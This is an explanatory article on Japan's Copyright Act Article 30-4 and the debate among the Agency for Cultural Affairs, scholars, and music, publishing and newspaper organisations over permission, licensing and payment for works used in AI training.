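# Japan's debate over payment and licensing for works used in AI training

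## What Article 30-4 permits and who is arguing about payment

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets AI developers copy books, songs, pictures and news articles to train their systems without permission or payment, within limits. Since 2023, music, publishing and newspaper organisations have asked for a right to refuse, a licence requirement or a share of the value. The Agency for Cultural Affairs (Bunkachō) says a payment required by law is hard to justify in copyright theory, and points to voluntary market deals.

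The Agency administers the Copyright Act and takes advice from the Council for Cultural Affairs, a standing body of outside experts. A subcommittee of the Council met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024 to discuss how the Act applies to generative AI. It heard from rights holders, AI companies and users, but its members were eight academics, four practising lawyers and a judge. It also took account of a parallel study group on intellectual property in the AI era, run by the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat. On 15 March 2024 the subcommittee adopted the Council's *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright".

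The General Understanding does not bind courts, and neither does the Agency's earlier guidance on Article 30-4, the *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方* (2019), or "Basic Approach". As of March 2024, Japanese courts had decided hardly any cases on generative AI.

Among the organisations asking for change, JASRAC is the best known abroad. It is a collective management organisation, which means it licenses music for composers, lyricists and music publishers and distributes the fees. The Nihon Shinbun Kyokai (Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association) represents newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters. The Japan Book Publishers Association and the Japan Magazine Publishers Association represent book and magazine publishers.

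### The conditions of the exception

Entering a work into a computer normally counts as reproduction, even inside a company, and Japan's Copyright Act reserves reproduction to the author. Without an exception, a developer would need permission for every protected text in a training set. Article 30-4, as in force on 21 May 2026, allows anyone to use a work by any method if the use meets a test of purpose, stays within the necessary extent and does not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests (Copyright Research and Information Center, *Copyright Act*, 2026).

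Whether Article 30-4 applies depends mostly on the user's purpose. The user must not aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in the work, or to let anyone else enjoy them. The Agency defines "enjoy" as satisfying a person's intellectual or emotional needs through reading, watching or listening. Only people can enjoy a work in this sense, so a machine that processes a novel does not. A court would consider the circumstances as well as the user's stated purpose, so a company that invites a crowd to a film screening could not rely on the exception by calling it a test of new imaging technology. A use also fails the test if enjoyment is only one of its purposes. For example, a shop that plays a Blu-ray disc so that customers can compare televisions wants to sell televisions, but it also knows that the customers are watching the film.

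Article 30-4 lists three typical non-enjoyment uses, and "information analysis" is the one that matters for AI. It means extracting language, sounds, images or other elements from many works, or from another large body of information, and comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing them. The other two are testing to develop technology, and computer processing in which no human perceives the work's expression. The three uses are only examples, so a use that fits none of them can still qualify.

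Lawyers disagree about whether analysis can ever have an enjoyment purpose. The subcommittee thought it can. If a developer deliberately trains a model so closely on certain works that it will output their creative expression, the developer has an enjoyment purpose as well as an analytical one, and the exception does not apply. The lawyer Matsushita (松下, 2025) rejects this in *機械学習への著作権法 30 条の 4の適用について*. He argues that machine learning involves no human perception, so there is nothing in it to enjoy, and that owners lose nothing by waiting to sue over the outputs. Tatsuhiro Ueno, who teaches law at Waseda University and sat on the subcommittee, finds its position understandable in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, because a separate provision, Article 47-5, already deals with analysis services that display small parts of the works they analyse. Wherever an enjoyment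 purpose exists and no other exception applies, the developer needs a licence under current law.

The requirement that copying be limited to what is necessary does little to restrict training. Deep learning needs a great deal of data, and the subcommittee accepted that copying on a huge scale does not by itself exceed that limit.

The last condition, the proviso, withdraws the exception where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the kind of work, its purpose and how the developer uses it. The Agency considers whether the use conflicts with the market for the work or blocks a future one. Its standard example is a developer who, without paying, copies a database for information analysis when the owner sells it for that purpose. The main legal dispute is over what else the proviso covers.

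Article 30-4 lacks several conditions found in other countries' laws. As Ueno points out, it does not restrict who may carry out the analysis or for what purpose, does not require lawful access to the copy, and gives copyright owners no way to opt out. He has called Japan a "paradise for machine learning", but insists that this applies only to training, not to infringing outputs.

### What changed in 2018

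Japan has had an exception for information analysis since 2009, the first in the world by Ueno's account. The original provision, Article 47-7, let people record or adapt works by computer for analysis. It excluded only databases made for people who do such analysis.

Industry then pressed for a broader exception modelled on American fair use, under which a court decides whether a use is fair in all the circumstances. The Agency explains that the Council's copyright subdivision preferred a set of narrower rules, partly because most Japanese companies dislike litigation and value clarity above flexibility. In 2017 the subdivision sorted uses into layers by how much they might harm copyright owners, and proposed the most flexible wording for uses that normally cause no harm. The current Article 30-4 belongs to that layer. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the amendment on 18 May 2018, and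 it took effect on 1 January 2019.

The new article covers every non-enjoyment use, while the old one covered only analysis, and it permits any method of use, including transfer and online transmission. The drafters also removed "statistical" from the definition of information analysis so that it would clearly cover methods such as deep learning. (The English version in Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970), which many foreign readers rely on, still has "statistical analysis".) To balance this wider scope, they replaced the narrow exclusion for databases with the general proviso. International treaties forbid exceptions that unreasonably prejudice authors, and the drafters wanted a safeguard in a provision broad enough to cover unforeseen uses.

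Scholars disagree about whether the swap gave owners more protection than they had before. The Agency said in 2019 that what the old articles had allowed would remain free, and a Diet committee passed a resolution to the same effect. Ueno infers from these statements that, for acts already lawful before 2018, the proviso still applies essentially only to databases made for analysis. Other scholars read the new wording as written, without that limit. The subcommittee recorded the narrower reading in a footnote but did not adopt it.

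### One newspaper article, from crawler to chatbot

The General Understanding distinguishes the points at which a developer might copy a work. Suppose a national newspaper publishes an article on its website, and a developer's crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, runs on a server in Japan. The subcommittee counted a server in Japan among the facts that make Japanese copyright law more likely to apply.

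To collect training data, the developer's crawler saves the newspaper's page, and the developer strips out menus and advertisements and adds the text to a dataset. This is copying, but Article 30-4 ordinarily permits it. The developer may also pass the dataset to another company, as long as the recipient uses it only to develop AI. If the newspaper also sells its articles as a database organised for analysis, for example through a paid data feed, mass copying from the public pages may infringe copyright in the database. On Ueno's reading, it still does not infringe copyright in the articles themselves.

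In pre-training, the developer runs the dataset through a program that adjusts the model's numerical parameters. Depending on the set-up, the program may make another copy of the article. The subcommittee thought that the finished model is usually not a copy of the works it was trained on. A model that is highly likely to reproduce the article, or something close to it, could be an exception, and a court might then order the developer to destroy it if the copying was unlawful.

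A second company takes the finished model and trains it further on a small collection that includes the article. It makes a new copy when it assembles the collection and perhaps another when it trains. If it wants a tool that sorts business news by industry, the exception should apply. If it wants the model to output the newspaper's own sentences, it has an enjoyment purpose and needs permission. If it wants the collection to influence the model strongly, the answer depends on whether it is aiming for outputs in which a reader can directly recognise the original expression.

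*Building a database for retrieval.* In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system looks up documents when a user asks a question and builds its answer from them. The operator first copies a newspaper article and converts it into vectors, lists of numbers that help software find passages related to the question. Article 30-4 can apply if the operator intends the answers to restate only the facts in new words, since anyone may use facts, but it cannot apply if the operator intends them to contain the article's wording. Article 47-5 may still allow a short extract if it is incidental to the search or analysis and minor in proportion, amount and precision of display. Using more than that generally requires the newspaper's permission.

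On this reading, the newspaper's claim to a fee is weakest for pre-training, the stage at which the largest models take in the most text, and strongest when a chatbot reproduces the newspaper's sentences for readers.

### Three ways to pay an owner

Rights holders and officials both talk of returning value to creators, but the phrase covers arrangements that leave the owner in very different positions.

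Copyright owners can ordinarily refuse to license a work, so a developer who wants to use it must accept the owner's terms or do without. Article 30-4 takes this power away for most AI training. Restoring it would require either a change in the law or a broad reading of the article's proviso.

Some website operators try to forbid analysis through their terms of use. Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works*, a law-firm survey, doubts that such terms are reliable. The Civil Code can exclude surprising and one-sided clauses from a standard-form contract. Even if a clause becomes part of the contract, a court might invalidate it as contrary to public policy. A study group on new intellectual property issues saw this as a significant possibility because Article 30-4 exists partly to promote AI innovation, though the group said that each case would depend on its facts.

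Under a compensation scheme (*hoshōkin*), the owner cannot forbid the use, but the statute requires someone to pay for it. Japan has several such schemes. People who make private recordings on certain digital equipment owe the copyright owner a reasonable sum, and so do libraries that send extracts to their users online. Textbook publishers pay according to a formula set by the Agency's commissioner, who takes ordinary royalty rates into account. Commercial examiners who reproduce a work in a test question pay an amount equal to the ordinary royalty. The 2018 act that gave Article 30-4 its present form also introduced compensation for works that schools transmit online for their classes, but it provided none for uses under Article 30-4.

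The remaining possibility is a voluntary contract for material that the developer could lawfully use for free. The subcommittee noted that academic publishers and newspapers sell licences of this kind, which combine text and data mining with a data feed. A developer may pay for clean files, prompt updates, access to a paywalled archive or legal certainty.

The law still affects how much a developer would pay. Suppose a newspaper's archive is worth 100 million yen to a developer, no other archive would do, and crawling and cleaning the public pages would cost 10 million. If the newspaper had a right to refuse, it could hold out for nearly 100 million. If the developer may lawfully crawl, it has no reason to pay much more than 10 million for the same text, and would pay more only for material the crawler cannot reach. Under a compensation scheme, the statute and whoever applied its formula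 would determine the amount, so neither figure would set it directly.

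## Why the Agency for Cultural Affairs rejects a statutory payment

The Agency's objection to a compensation scheme comes from a single paragraph near the end of the 2024 General Understanding, in section 5(4). The subcommittee could keep it short because it had already explained what it thought copyright protects. In full, the argument runs:

1. Copyright protects an owner's chance to collect payment from people who want to enjoy what the work expresses.
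2. Copying a work for analysis gives nobody that enjoyment.
3. Such copying therefore does not normally harm any interest that copyright protects.
4. A compensation scheme in the Copyright Act would therefore be "difficult to explain" in theory.

The Copyright Act gives authors control over particular acts, such as copying and transmission, but not over reading a book or remembering it. It protects expression but not ideas or styles, because owning those would restrict speech and research. The subcommittee wanted the rules for AI to be consistent with those for people who create without it. By that standard, a novelist who reads a hundred thrillers before writing one owes their authors nothing for what she has learned. The comparison is imperfect because somebody usually bought the copies she read, whereas Article 30-4 does not require developers to have lawful access to the works they copy.

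The subcommittee's conclusion also assumes, without defending the claim, that compensation exists to make up for harm. Someone might accept that training harms no protected interest and still think that developers should share profits they could not have made without other people's work. The subcommittee's argument implies only that such a payment would need a justification from outside copyright theory.

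The subcommittee called for a discussion, not limited to copyright law, of how to promote payment through the market. It wanted to sustain a "virtuous circle" of creative work, but it named no mechanism, price or deadline. It said it was not proposing immediate legislation and might revisit the document as court cases, technology and foreign law developed.

There is no confirmed revision so far. In *「知的財産推進計画2025」の進捗状況*, the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat in April 2026 listed the Agency's work on AI and copyright as the March 2024 document and a July 2024 checklist. Tech Jack Solutions reported an update in May 2026, in *Japan Copyright Agency Updates AI Guidance*, but relied on a secondary analysis and cautioned that it had not independently verified the original.

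### Private recording and school use

Japan's compensation schemes for private recording and school use are easier to explain under the Agency's theory. People who record a concert at home later listen to it, perhaps instead of buying a copy. Pupils who receive a poem online from their teacher read it. In both cases someone enjoys the work without the owner's permission, so compensation replaces income that copyright exists to secure. The body that runs the school owes the payment for school use. Both schemes require a reasonable sum, with no fixed figure.

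If the Agency is right that training normally harms no protected interest, a compensation scheme for AI would have no comparable loss to measure and would need another way to set the amount. Textbook publishers and commercial examiners already pay sums linked to ordinary royalties, but voluntary licences would have to establish an ordinary price for training. Supporters of compensation therefore also have a reason to want the licensing market that the subcommittee recommended.

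### Whether competing output counts as harm

Record companies reject the claim that training is normally harmless. In *「AI と著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に関する意見*, its 12 February response to the subcommittee's draft, the Recording Industry Association of Japan (2024) argued that the drafters of the 2018 amendment exempted uses with little effect on the market for works, and did not foresee that training would lead to so much competing material so quickly. It added that AI-generated music was flowing into subscription services and affecting rights holders' business, but gave no figures.

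The subcommittee pointed out that AI capable of generating works already existed when officials prepared the amendment. The government's 2016 intellectual property plan had discussed "AI creations". This shows that the technology was known, but it does not address the association's point about scale. The subcommittee itself traced rights holders' complaints to the later spread of generative AI. It also accepted that anyone applying the proviso should consider changes in technology and in how people use works, so a harm that the drafters missed could still matter.

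The subcommittee then had to decide whether lost demand counts as harm under the proviso. The prevailing view was that it does not, as long as the AI's output shares only ideas or style with the works used in training. Several members disagreed because they thought the "interests of the copyright owner" might extend beyond losses from infringement, so the exception might not apply if AI output displaced demand for a particular creator or work. According to Ueno, this is the only place where the subcommittee recorded a minority opinion in the main text instead of a footnote.

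Ueno opposes the minority view. He doubts that losing customers to output that copies no protected expression can "unreasonably" prejudice an owner's interests. He compares this loss of customers with what can happen after reverse engineering, in which a company studies a rival's program to learn how it works. Everyone agrees that Article 30-4 permits reverse engineering, even though the company may then write a competing program and take the rival's customers. He also fears that the minority view would discourage developers from building specialised models.

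Yoshiyuki Tamura (2025), another copyright scholar, reaches the same conclusion in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題*. Supporters of wider protection argue that imitating a manga artist's style used to take considerable skill, which limited the damage, but AI now lets anyone do it. Tamura replies that if many more people can produce high-quality work, there is less need to strengthen creators' incentives. He also warns that rights are politically hard to withdraw once granted.

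The two sides disagree about what an "interest" is. If it means control over protected expression, original-sounding songs cannot harm it, however many there are. If it includes income, a court would need evidence of lost sales, and the copyright owner would have to link those losses to the particular work that the developer copied, because the proviso concerns that work. A band whose songs make up a millionth of a training set could hardly show that copying its songs, rather than everyone else's, had reduced its audience. The minority view would therefore help copyright owners most when a developer trains a model on one creator's works, the case the subcommittee was debating.

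Even a victory on this point would only restore the need for permission, not produce a compensation scheme. The Recording Industry Association wants that need restored. It agreed with the subcommittee that Japan should not adopt an exception with compensation attached, but its reason was that owners need control over training. It asked the subcommittee to drop the claim that training is normally harmless. It also questioned how the theory applies to sound recordings, which have their own protection under the Act but are not expressions of thoughts or feelings.

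Tamura defends the exception on different grounds from the Agency's. He thinks its main purpose is to let developers process large amounts of material without checking the rights in each item. In his view, the exception cannot be explained only by the harmlessness of such use, because the pre-2018 version already excluded databases made for analysis. He infers that legislators wanted the owners of those databases to earn money from the analysis itself, even though nobody was enjoying the contents.

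Tamura does not discuss compensation, but his account makes a payment scheme easier to justify. If the exception exists because asking permission would be impractical, a payment that requires no permission would not contradict that reason. The objection would then be practical, because someone would still have to work out whose works a developer had used and how to divide the money.

### Where developers still need permission

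Developers already need permission when they train a model to reproduce a work's protected expression, so an owner can charge for that use. However, it is hard to prove what the developer intended. The subcommittee thought that a few outputs resembling a work would not normally be enough, but that a "remarkably" high frequency of them could count as evidence. It added "remarkably" after Ueno objected that developers might otherwise feel obliged to prevent every frequent resemblance. Tamura still finds the test too vague, because a model trained on the open internet may often draw a famous character when users ask for it by name. The subcommittee partly addressed this by not counting resemblances that users had deliberately sought.

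A small training set drawn from one artist also raises the question of how to separate style from expression. Copyright law lets anyone imitate a style, but the subcommittee noted that an artist's works may also share protected expression.

Owners may also be entitled to money when an AI system's output infringes their copyright. Even users who did not know the original work and were not careless may have to pay the equivalent of a reasonable licence fee, because they would otherwise have gained at the owner's expense. This payment is for the output and gives the owner no general claim to payment for training.

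### The news site with a paid data feed

The proviso gives some copyright owners another way to charge. For example, a news site that sells a data feed for analysis may be able to invoke the proviso when a developer copies the site's free public pages instead of buying the feed.

The site would still have to prove three things. First, someone must have selected or systematically arranged the database's contents in a creative way, or the Act does not protect it. Second, the database must be organised for analysis, and Ueno argues that an ordinary article archive does not qualify merely because the publisher offers a licence to mine it. Third, the developer must have copied enough to reproduce the creative part, which Ueno identifies as the editors' choice of which events to cover. On his reading, a crawler that collects 50 scattered articles would probably not copy this choice, but one that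 collects ten years of political coverage might.

If a site has no data feed and only posts a notice refusing AI training, the notice does not remove its works from the exception in Article 30-4. Copyright exceptions exist to permit certain uses without the owner's consent, so the subcommittee found it hard to see how an objection alone could have that effect.

A site can also use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated collectors may not copy. By itself, the block is little more than a machine-readable refusal. It carries more weight if the site has previously built or licensed databases for analysis, because a court could then infer that the site is protecting a product it plans to sell. A developer who bypasses the block and copies the pages in bulk may damage that future market, so the proviso could apply. The subcommittee thought that blocking several of the main AI crawlers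 could support the inference, even if the site doesn't block them all.

Members also disagreed about this example. Some thought that getting round a block would not necessarily damage a future market, or that the proviso should not apply even if it did. Tamura would apply the proviso, and would not require a record of licensing. He argues that developers can skip blocked pages without threatening large-scale training, because robots.txt is already a standard that crawlers can follow automatically. He would let developers copy a site that sells a data feed but leaves its pages unblocked, because they could not be expected to search for a licence offer behind every page. His rule would be simpler for both sides, and small publishers that have never sold data could use it.

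A site that blocks all crawlers may disappear from search results. As of 2024, a site could block AI training crawlers only by name, not as a group. The subcommittee therefore urged developers to publish the names of their crawlers, and owners to announce which databases they sell or plan to sell.

In Ueno's view, such a claim covers only the database, not each article in it. The same view appears in a footnote to the General Understanding, and he says he pressed the subcommittee to make the main text clear on the point. If a freelance journalist kept the copyright in an article, the news site could sue over the copying of its database, but the journalist could not use the same argument to sue over the article. Any share of the licence fees would depend on the journalist's contract with the site.

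In its July 2024 checklist, the Agency tells authors that they can legally prevent unauthorised training by making sure that a collection containing their works is on sale as a training dataset. Ueno warns that this could mislead them because, on his reading, they cannot prevent it through the copyright in their own works. He thinks the owner of the database, however, could ask a court to stop a crawl before the copying is complete if it is likely to end in a copy of the database.

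### The business case for the exception

The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business group, praised the subcommittee's draft in February 2024. It wanted Japan to make full use of Article 30-4 and expected the draft to help developers collect training data more smoothly by clarifying the risks they had to manage. It also argued that competitive AI depends on a steady supply of good creative work, so developers have an interest in creators' continued success.

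JANE did not comment on the compensation paragraph, but it asked the government to help build a market for training licences, including through non-binding rules. It welcomed the robots.txt example and said it understood that most AI developers already respect such blocks, though it offered no data. If so, Tamura's simpler rule would add little burden for those developers. JANE also wanted more certainty about the line between style and expression, complaining that the draft relied heavily on it without showing developers where it falls.

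The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents enterprise software companies, made a related argument to a government study group on 21 April 2026. Its submission, *プリンシプル・コード（案）に関するBSAの提言*, criticized the draft Principles Code, a non-binding government code on transparency and intellectual property for providers of generative AI. BSA supported the aim of making AI more trustworthy and transparent, but feared that the code would discourage innovation, make the law less predictable and expose trade secrets. It also thought that the code could become compulsory in practice, and that the draft needed revision if Japan was to become the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in.

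These objections concern disclosure and do not show that paying for works would be unjustified or unaffordable. They do affect how a compensation scheme could work, because dividing the money according to use would require developers to reveal which works they had copied. In 2024, the Recording Industry Association had asked for a duty to record this information and disclose it to the parties concerned, mainly so that owners could prove infringement.

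## What music, publishing and newspaper organisations ask for

Japan's music, publishing and newspaper organisations want developers to get permission before training AI on their works, or at least to respect a refusal. They expect to earn fees from the licences that developers would then need, and have mostly not asked for the compensation scheme that the Agency rejects. They also want developers to disclose what they have copied, because owners cannot refuse or charge for a use they do not know about.

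### Songwriters and the right to choose

JASRAC published its position on 24 July 2023, after months of discussion with songwriters and among its board members. It accepted that AI could benefit creators and culture if developers respected the "creative cycle". But it feared that unlimited training on human works would lead to a flood of AI-generated works that could replace the human ones (*The Fundamental Perspectives on AI-generated Works and Copyright Issues are as follows*, English translation by the blogger jaredvennett, 2023).

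On 18 October 2023, JASRAC director Kawabe explained JASRAC's demands to the Cabinet Office study group, according to the minutes of the group's second meeting (2023). He rejected the Agency's separation of training from output, because songwriters also fear losing work to AI-generated songs that don't copy existing ones. He cited a warning from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, that AI trained on creators' works could compete with them far faster and more cheaply than any person could. Japanese songwriters had told JASRAC that they considered this unfair, unlike competition from other songwriters.

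JASRAC asked the government to consider:

- a legal way for owners to choose whether developers may train on their works;
- a duty on developers to record the works they use and disclose them;
- a rule presuming that an output derives from a work if the model was trained on it, since owners must otherwise prove the connection to win an infringement case;
- penalties for people who falsely claim authorship of AI output that copyright does not protect.

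Okumura, a member of the study group, asked whether owners needed a choice over training even if the outputs resembled none of their works. Kawabe said they did. JASRAC was therefore claiming control over training itself, so better output filters would not satisfy it.

It also doubted that voluntary deals could pay songwriters. Few could negotiate with an AI company on their own, and many do not own the recordings of their songs, so they have no audio files to sell. Kawabe knew of no collective management organisation, in Japan or abroad, that had set up payments for training without a legal right to rely on. European societies were then studying how to base licences on their right to opt out, but he had not heard of a scheme that worked well.

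Another member, Sadoshima, who runs an agency for creators, worried about how JASRAC would share out the money. If it used software to trace which songs had influenced an AI-generated one, people might demand the same test for songs by humans, and new artists would owe money to everyone they had learned from. Kawabe avoided this problem by describing a licence for the training itself, with fees based on which works a developer used and how, though he did not propose a tariff. A developer that trained on 10,000 songs would pay for all 10,000, whether or not its model ever produced anything like them. If it later retrained the model on different material, JASRAC would assess the use again.

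Sadoshima then raised a harder case, in which a songwriter refuses to allow training and someone else writes a legal soundalike and licenses that instead. The model still learns the style, and the imitator collects the fee. Kawabe knew of no technical remedy. A right to refuse could not stop a model from learning the songwriter's style from other people's works, though it would protect the songwriter's own.

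In January 2024 JASRAC and eight other bodies, among them the Recording Industry Association and organisations for performers, music publishers and concert promoters, formed a council on AI. In their founding statement, *「AIに関する音楽団体協議会」の設置について* (2024), they objected that Article 30-4 gives owners no say when developers train generative AI for profit. Musicians could lose work to systems trained on their own recordings and songs. The council promised proposals but did not yet demand a particular remedy. JASRAC's June 2026 rule, which Sekiguchi (2026) reported in *JASRAC's AI rule makes human authorship gateway to Japan music royalties*, concerns royalties on songs made with AI, not payment for training.

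### Publishers and prior licences

On 17 August 2023, Japan's book and magazine publishers' associations issued a joint statement with the newspaper association and the Japan Photographic Copyright Association, *生成ＡＩに関する共同声明* (2023). They argued that generative AI cannot work without large amounts of copyrighted material, which developers mostly collect from the internet without consent or payment. They said that if AI produces content in bulk and none of the value returns to authors, authors will lose opportunities to create and struggle to earn a living. They also complained that Article 30-4 does not prohibit training on pirated copies.

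The four associations asked only for a clearer reading of the proviso, an assessment of whether the law needed amending, and talks with officials, not for a veto or a fee.

By April 2026 the book and magazine publishers were asking for more. In slides on the draft Principles Code (2026), they and a digital publishers' association told the Cabinet Office study group that developers should, as a rule, train only under prior agreements with rights holders, especially for commercial AI. They argued that developers would also benefit, because their businesses would run more smoothly if they planned for rights holders' objections. They wanted developers to explain how they kept pirated material out of training data, and to restrict tools that let users train a model further on a particular creator's works when this was likely to infringe copyright.

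The publishers also pointed to the European Union, where copyright owners can opt out under certain conditions. An opt-out gives owners less than a prior-permission rule would, because a developer may use a novel if the novelist does nothing. The publishers' proposal would bring back much of the rights-checking that Tamura thinks Article 30-4 exists to avoid. Developers would find this checking hardest for old books whose authors they cannot trace.

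To show that licensing is practical, the publishers summarised a March 2026 report by Britain's Publishers Association. The report described an established market that had grown out of licences for text and data mining, and forecast that the number of participating publishers would nearly double during 2026. Licences for RAG were growing especially fast because publishers could measure each use and charge for it, which gave them a regular income.

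That evidence comes from a trade body that wants the market to succeed. British law also differs from Japan's. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Opinion on the Use of News Content by Generative AI* (2023) noted that the British exception for analysis does not cover commercial use. A British publisher can therefore threaten to refuse permission, which gives developers a reason to pay that they often lack in Japan. The British example supports the publishers' case for changing the law more than it supports the Agency's hope that a market will grow under the present one.

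### Newspapers and the meaning of enjoyment

In that opinion, published in May 2023, the newspaper association explained why rights holders had not fought the 2018 amendment. It said officials had stressed the need for Japanese search engines, mentioned AI only a few times and never warned that AI could produce new works that threatened rights holders.

At that stage the newspaper association asked the government to examine "appropriate measures" and called for rules requiring developers to disclose whose news content they had used. Five months later it urged the Agency's subcommittee to support an early revision of copyright law, according to Asia News Network's *Newspaper association urges copyright law revision regarding AI* (2023). On 2 November 2023, in *ＡＩ時代における知的財産権に関する意見* (2023), it asked for an amendment to Article 30-4 that would at least let copyright owners refuse training or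 require developers to get permission. It considered fair payment a matter of course, given what newspapers spend on reporting.

The association also argued that the existing exception should not cover generative AI. It said developers train these systems to satisfy users' intellectual and emotional needs, so it makes little sense to call their purpose non-enjoyment. This argument echoes the Agency's definition of enjoyment but applies it to the output instead of the copied work. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem enjoys the poem, not the thousands of news reports that helped the model learn Japanese. On the association's reading, the exception would cover hardly any generative AI. Its argument is much stronger when a chatbot repeats the wording of a recent news report, because the user is reading what the journalist wrote.

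The association's other legal argument was that free crawling competes with the article data that newspapers sell, so the proviso should apply. Its representatives made this argument to the Cabinet Office study group on 7 November, according to the minutes of the third meeting (2023). Fukuyama, of the *Asahi Shimbun*, said that developers were taking articles through the back door when they could come to the front door and buy them. However, buying existing data did not automatically give a developer the right to train generative AI on it, since each newspaper would decide that by contract. A *Nikkei* representative said that his company sold its text collections to universities and research institutes.

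Members questioned the association's examples of harm. The association showed an answer from Microsoft's Bing that, by one member's estimate, matched more than half of a *Yomiuri Shimbun* article, and a Google answer that appeared to draw on a paywalled *Mainichi Shimbun* article. Fukui, another member, pointed out that Bing had probably found the *Yomiuri* article through a search and then summarised it. If so, the example concerned the limits on search extracts in Article 47-5, not training under Article 30-4. The *Nikkei* representative agreed. Fukui warned that the debate would not progress unless newspapers produced examples of harm from training. Another member entered similar questions during the meeting and got noticeably different answers, one quoting only two lines.

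Okumura noticed that the association spoke of "news content" instead of copyrighted works, and asked whether it also wanted protection for facts and the effort of gathering them. Fukuyama said it did. Reporters can spend weeks establishing a fact that anyone is then free to repeat, and even a full right to refuse training would not change that. Fukuyama accepted that copyright law alone could not deal with everything the industry faced.

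### Blocking crawlers and losing readers

Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary told the same meeting that opt-out legislation was unnecessary because copyright owners could already use robots.txt. It argued that training on limited data would make answers less accurate and more biased. When Fukui asked how widely developers respected robots.txt, Microsoft could not say, because OpenAI trained the models behind its services.

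The newspaper association returned to this question on 4 June 2025 in its *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025). It said that getting permission was still the proper course, but focused on making refusals effective. Its members' articles had appeared as references in AI answers even though their sites had robots.txt in place. This suggests that refusals were failing, although AI companies can also get articles from other websites or, as the association acknowledged, from data suppliers. The association therefore wanted the law to require all data collectors, not only AI companies, to disclose their crawlers' names. It also wanted a standard way for websites to block AI crawlers without disappearing from ordinary search results.

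A site's refusal already has more legal force for AI search than for training. The association pointed out that, under the regulations for Article 47-5, a search service cannot use the exception for short extracts if the site has used robots.txt to prohibit collection. Article 30-4, the exception that covers training, has no such rule.

In November 2025, in comments on the government's AI plan (2025), the association said that contracts and payments had hardly progressed. It asked the government to obtain permission and pay fairly for any datasets it built and, when buying AI systems, to consider whether the developers had cleared the rights. A month later it asked for copyright law to include a duty to respect a news organisation's refusal, according to Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Calls for Protecting Content from AI*.

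By then its main concern was "zero-click search", in which people read an AI-generated answer and never visit the source. The association had mentioned the problem in 2023, but in its December 2025 submission it warned that zero-click search could undermine news organisations and the public's right to know. On 20 April 2026 it issued a separate statement on AI search services, and the next day it told the study group in its slides (2026) that the problem was getting worse, without giving traffic figures.

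### Circulation and revenue

Newspapers have lost many readers since generative AI became popular, but the losses began earlier. The association's members sold 28.59 million copies a day in October 2023, 7.3% fewer than a year before, according to *2023年の新聞界* by Abe (阿部), who works for the association. By October 2025, daily sales had fallen another 13% to 24.87 million, though the number of titles counted had also dropped from 110 to 104. The annual decline had slowed to 6.6%, according to Abe's *2025年の新聞界* (2026). This slowdown is some evidence against the idea that AI is driving people to cancel their newspapers, although other changes could have hidden such an effect.

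The 85 companies in the association's survey had revenue of 1.3109 trillion yen in the 2024 financial year, up 0.2% from the year before and the first increase in 13 years. Income from newspaper sales fell by 3.0% and advertising income by 1.6%, but a 6.4% rise in other income made up for both. The total is therefore not evidence of an industry-wide loss from AI or of a healthy news business.

If readers stop clicking, newspapers' online advertising income should fall first. It fell by 6.2% in 2024, to 19.5 billion yen. The explanations Abe reports are that advertisers moved money to video elsewhere and that advertising prices fell. Fewer clicks may have contributed, but these figures don't show whether they did. Digital business brought in an average of only 2.48% of revenue at 63 general newspapers, so even a serious loss of online readers might barely affect the industry's total revenue.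 The financial figures end in March 2025, before the association's strongest warnings about AI search.

None of this measures the licence fees that newspapers say they should have received. A newspaper can miss out on a fee without losing readers, and the missing fee would not appear in its accounts.

### Where the groups' interests differ

The industries agree most closely on disclosure. In April 2026, the newspaper association and the Recording Industry Association (2026) both supported the draft Principles Code and wanted the government to consider legislation if voluntary compliance failed.

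The organisations agree less on how rights holders should refuse the use of their works. Newspapers run their own websites and can block a crawler in minutes, so a law that enforced robots.txt would help them quickly. Songwriters often depend on other companies to distribute their music. Kawabe told the study group that songwriters have no practical way to make every distributor use a technical block, which is why JASRAC wanted a right attached to the work itself. Robots.txt on a publisher's site also wouldn't protect pirated copies on other sites.

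The groups would also collect and share fees differently. JASRAC already licenses songs for many owners and could add AI training to the uses it covers, while newspapers expect to negotiate company by company. Book publishers also have to settle terms with their authors. By April 2026 the Japan Book Publishers Association had begun work on AI clauses for its standard author contract and on principles for supplying books to AI companies.

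## What came of the licensing proposals

The government has tried to encourage voluntary licences without changing Article 30-4. The Cabinet Office study group explained the approach in its non-binding interim report of May 2024. The group thought that law, technology and contracts each have limits and should support one another. For example, a newspaper could keep crawlers out with a password and sell its articles to developers by contract. Bypassing the password might be a crime under Japan's law on unauthorised computer access.

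The study group agreed with the Agency that a uniform payment for lawful uses would be hard to explain in theory. It added that rights holders would be difficult to identify in practice. Some respondents to its consultation thought it unrealistic to trace the owner of everything a developer had collected and divide the profits fairly.

The group therefore had to explain why a developer would pay for works it may use for free. Its main answer was that owners could charge for quality, by preparing well-organised files for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. Article 30-4 does not stop the two sides from agreeing a price, even for things that copyright does not protect, such as the labour behind a work. A newspaper, for example, could charge for facts that its reporters spent weeks establishing, if it found a willing buyer.

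The group also suggested that creators could sell their own AI models, use AI in their work, or go to court or mediation when someone infringes their rights. These options may earn them money, but using a chatbot to write faster does not get a novelist paid for the novels its developer copied.

### Why a developer would sign

On 21 April 2026, the newspaper association told the study group that contracts were not working. Newspapers could not see how developers used their articles, and the largest AI companies had far more bargaining power. Developers also had little reason to sign, because they could collect the articles without permission.

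At the same meeting, BSA argued against new disclosure duties. It was not replying to the newspapers, but its comments came closest to an answer. According to the minutes (2026), BSA said that AI companies train lawfully under Article 30-4 and that developers and rights holders can already talk directly, including about commercial licences. It gave no figures for completed deals.

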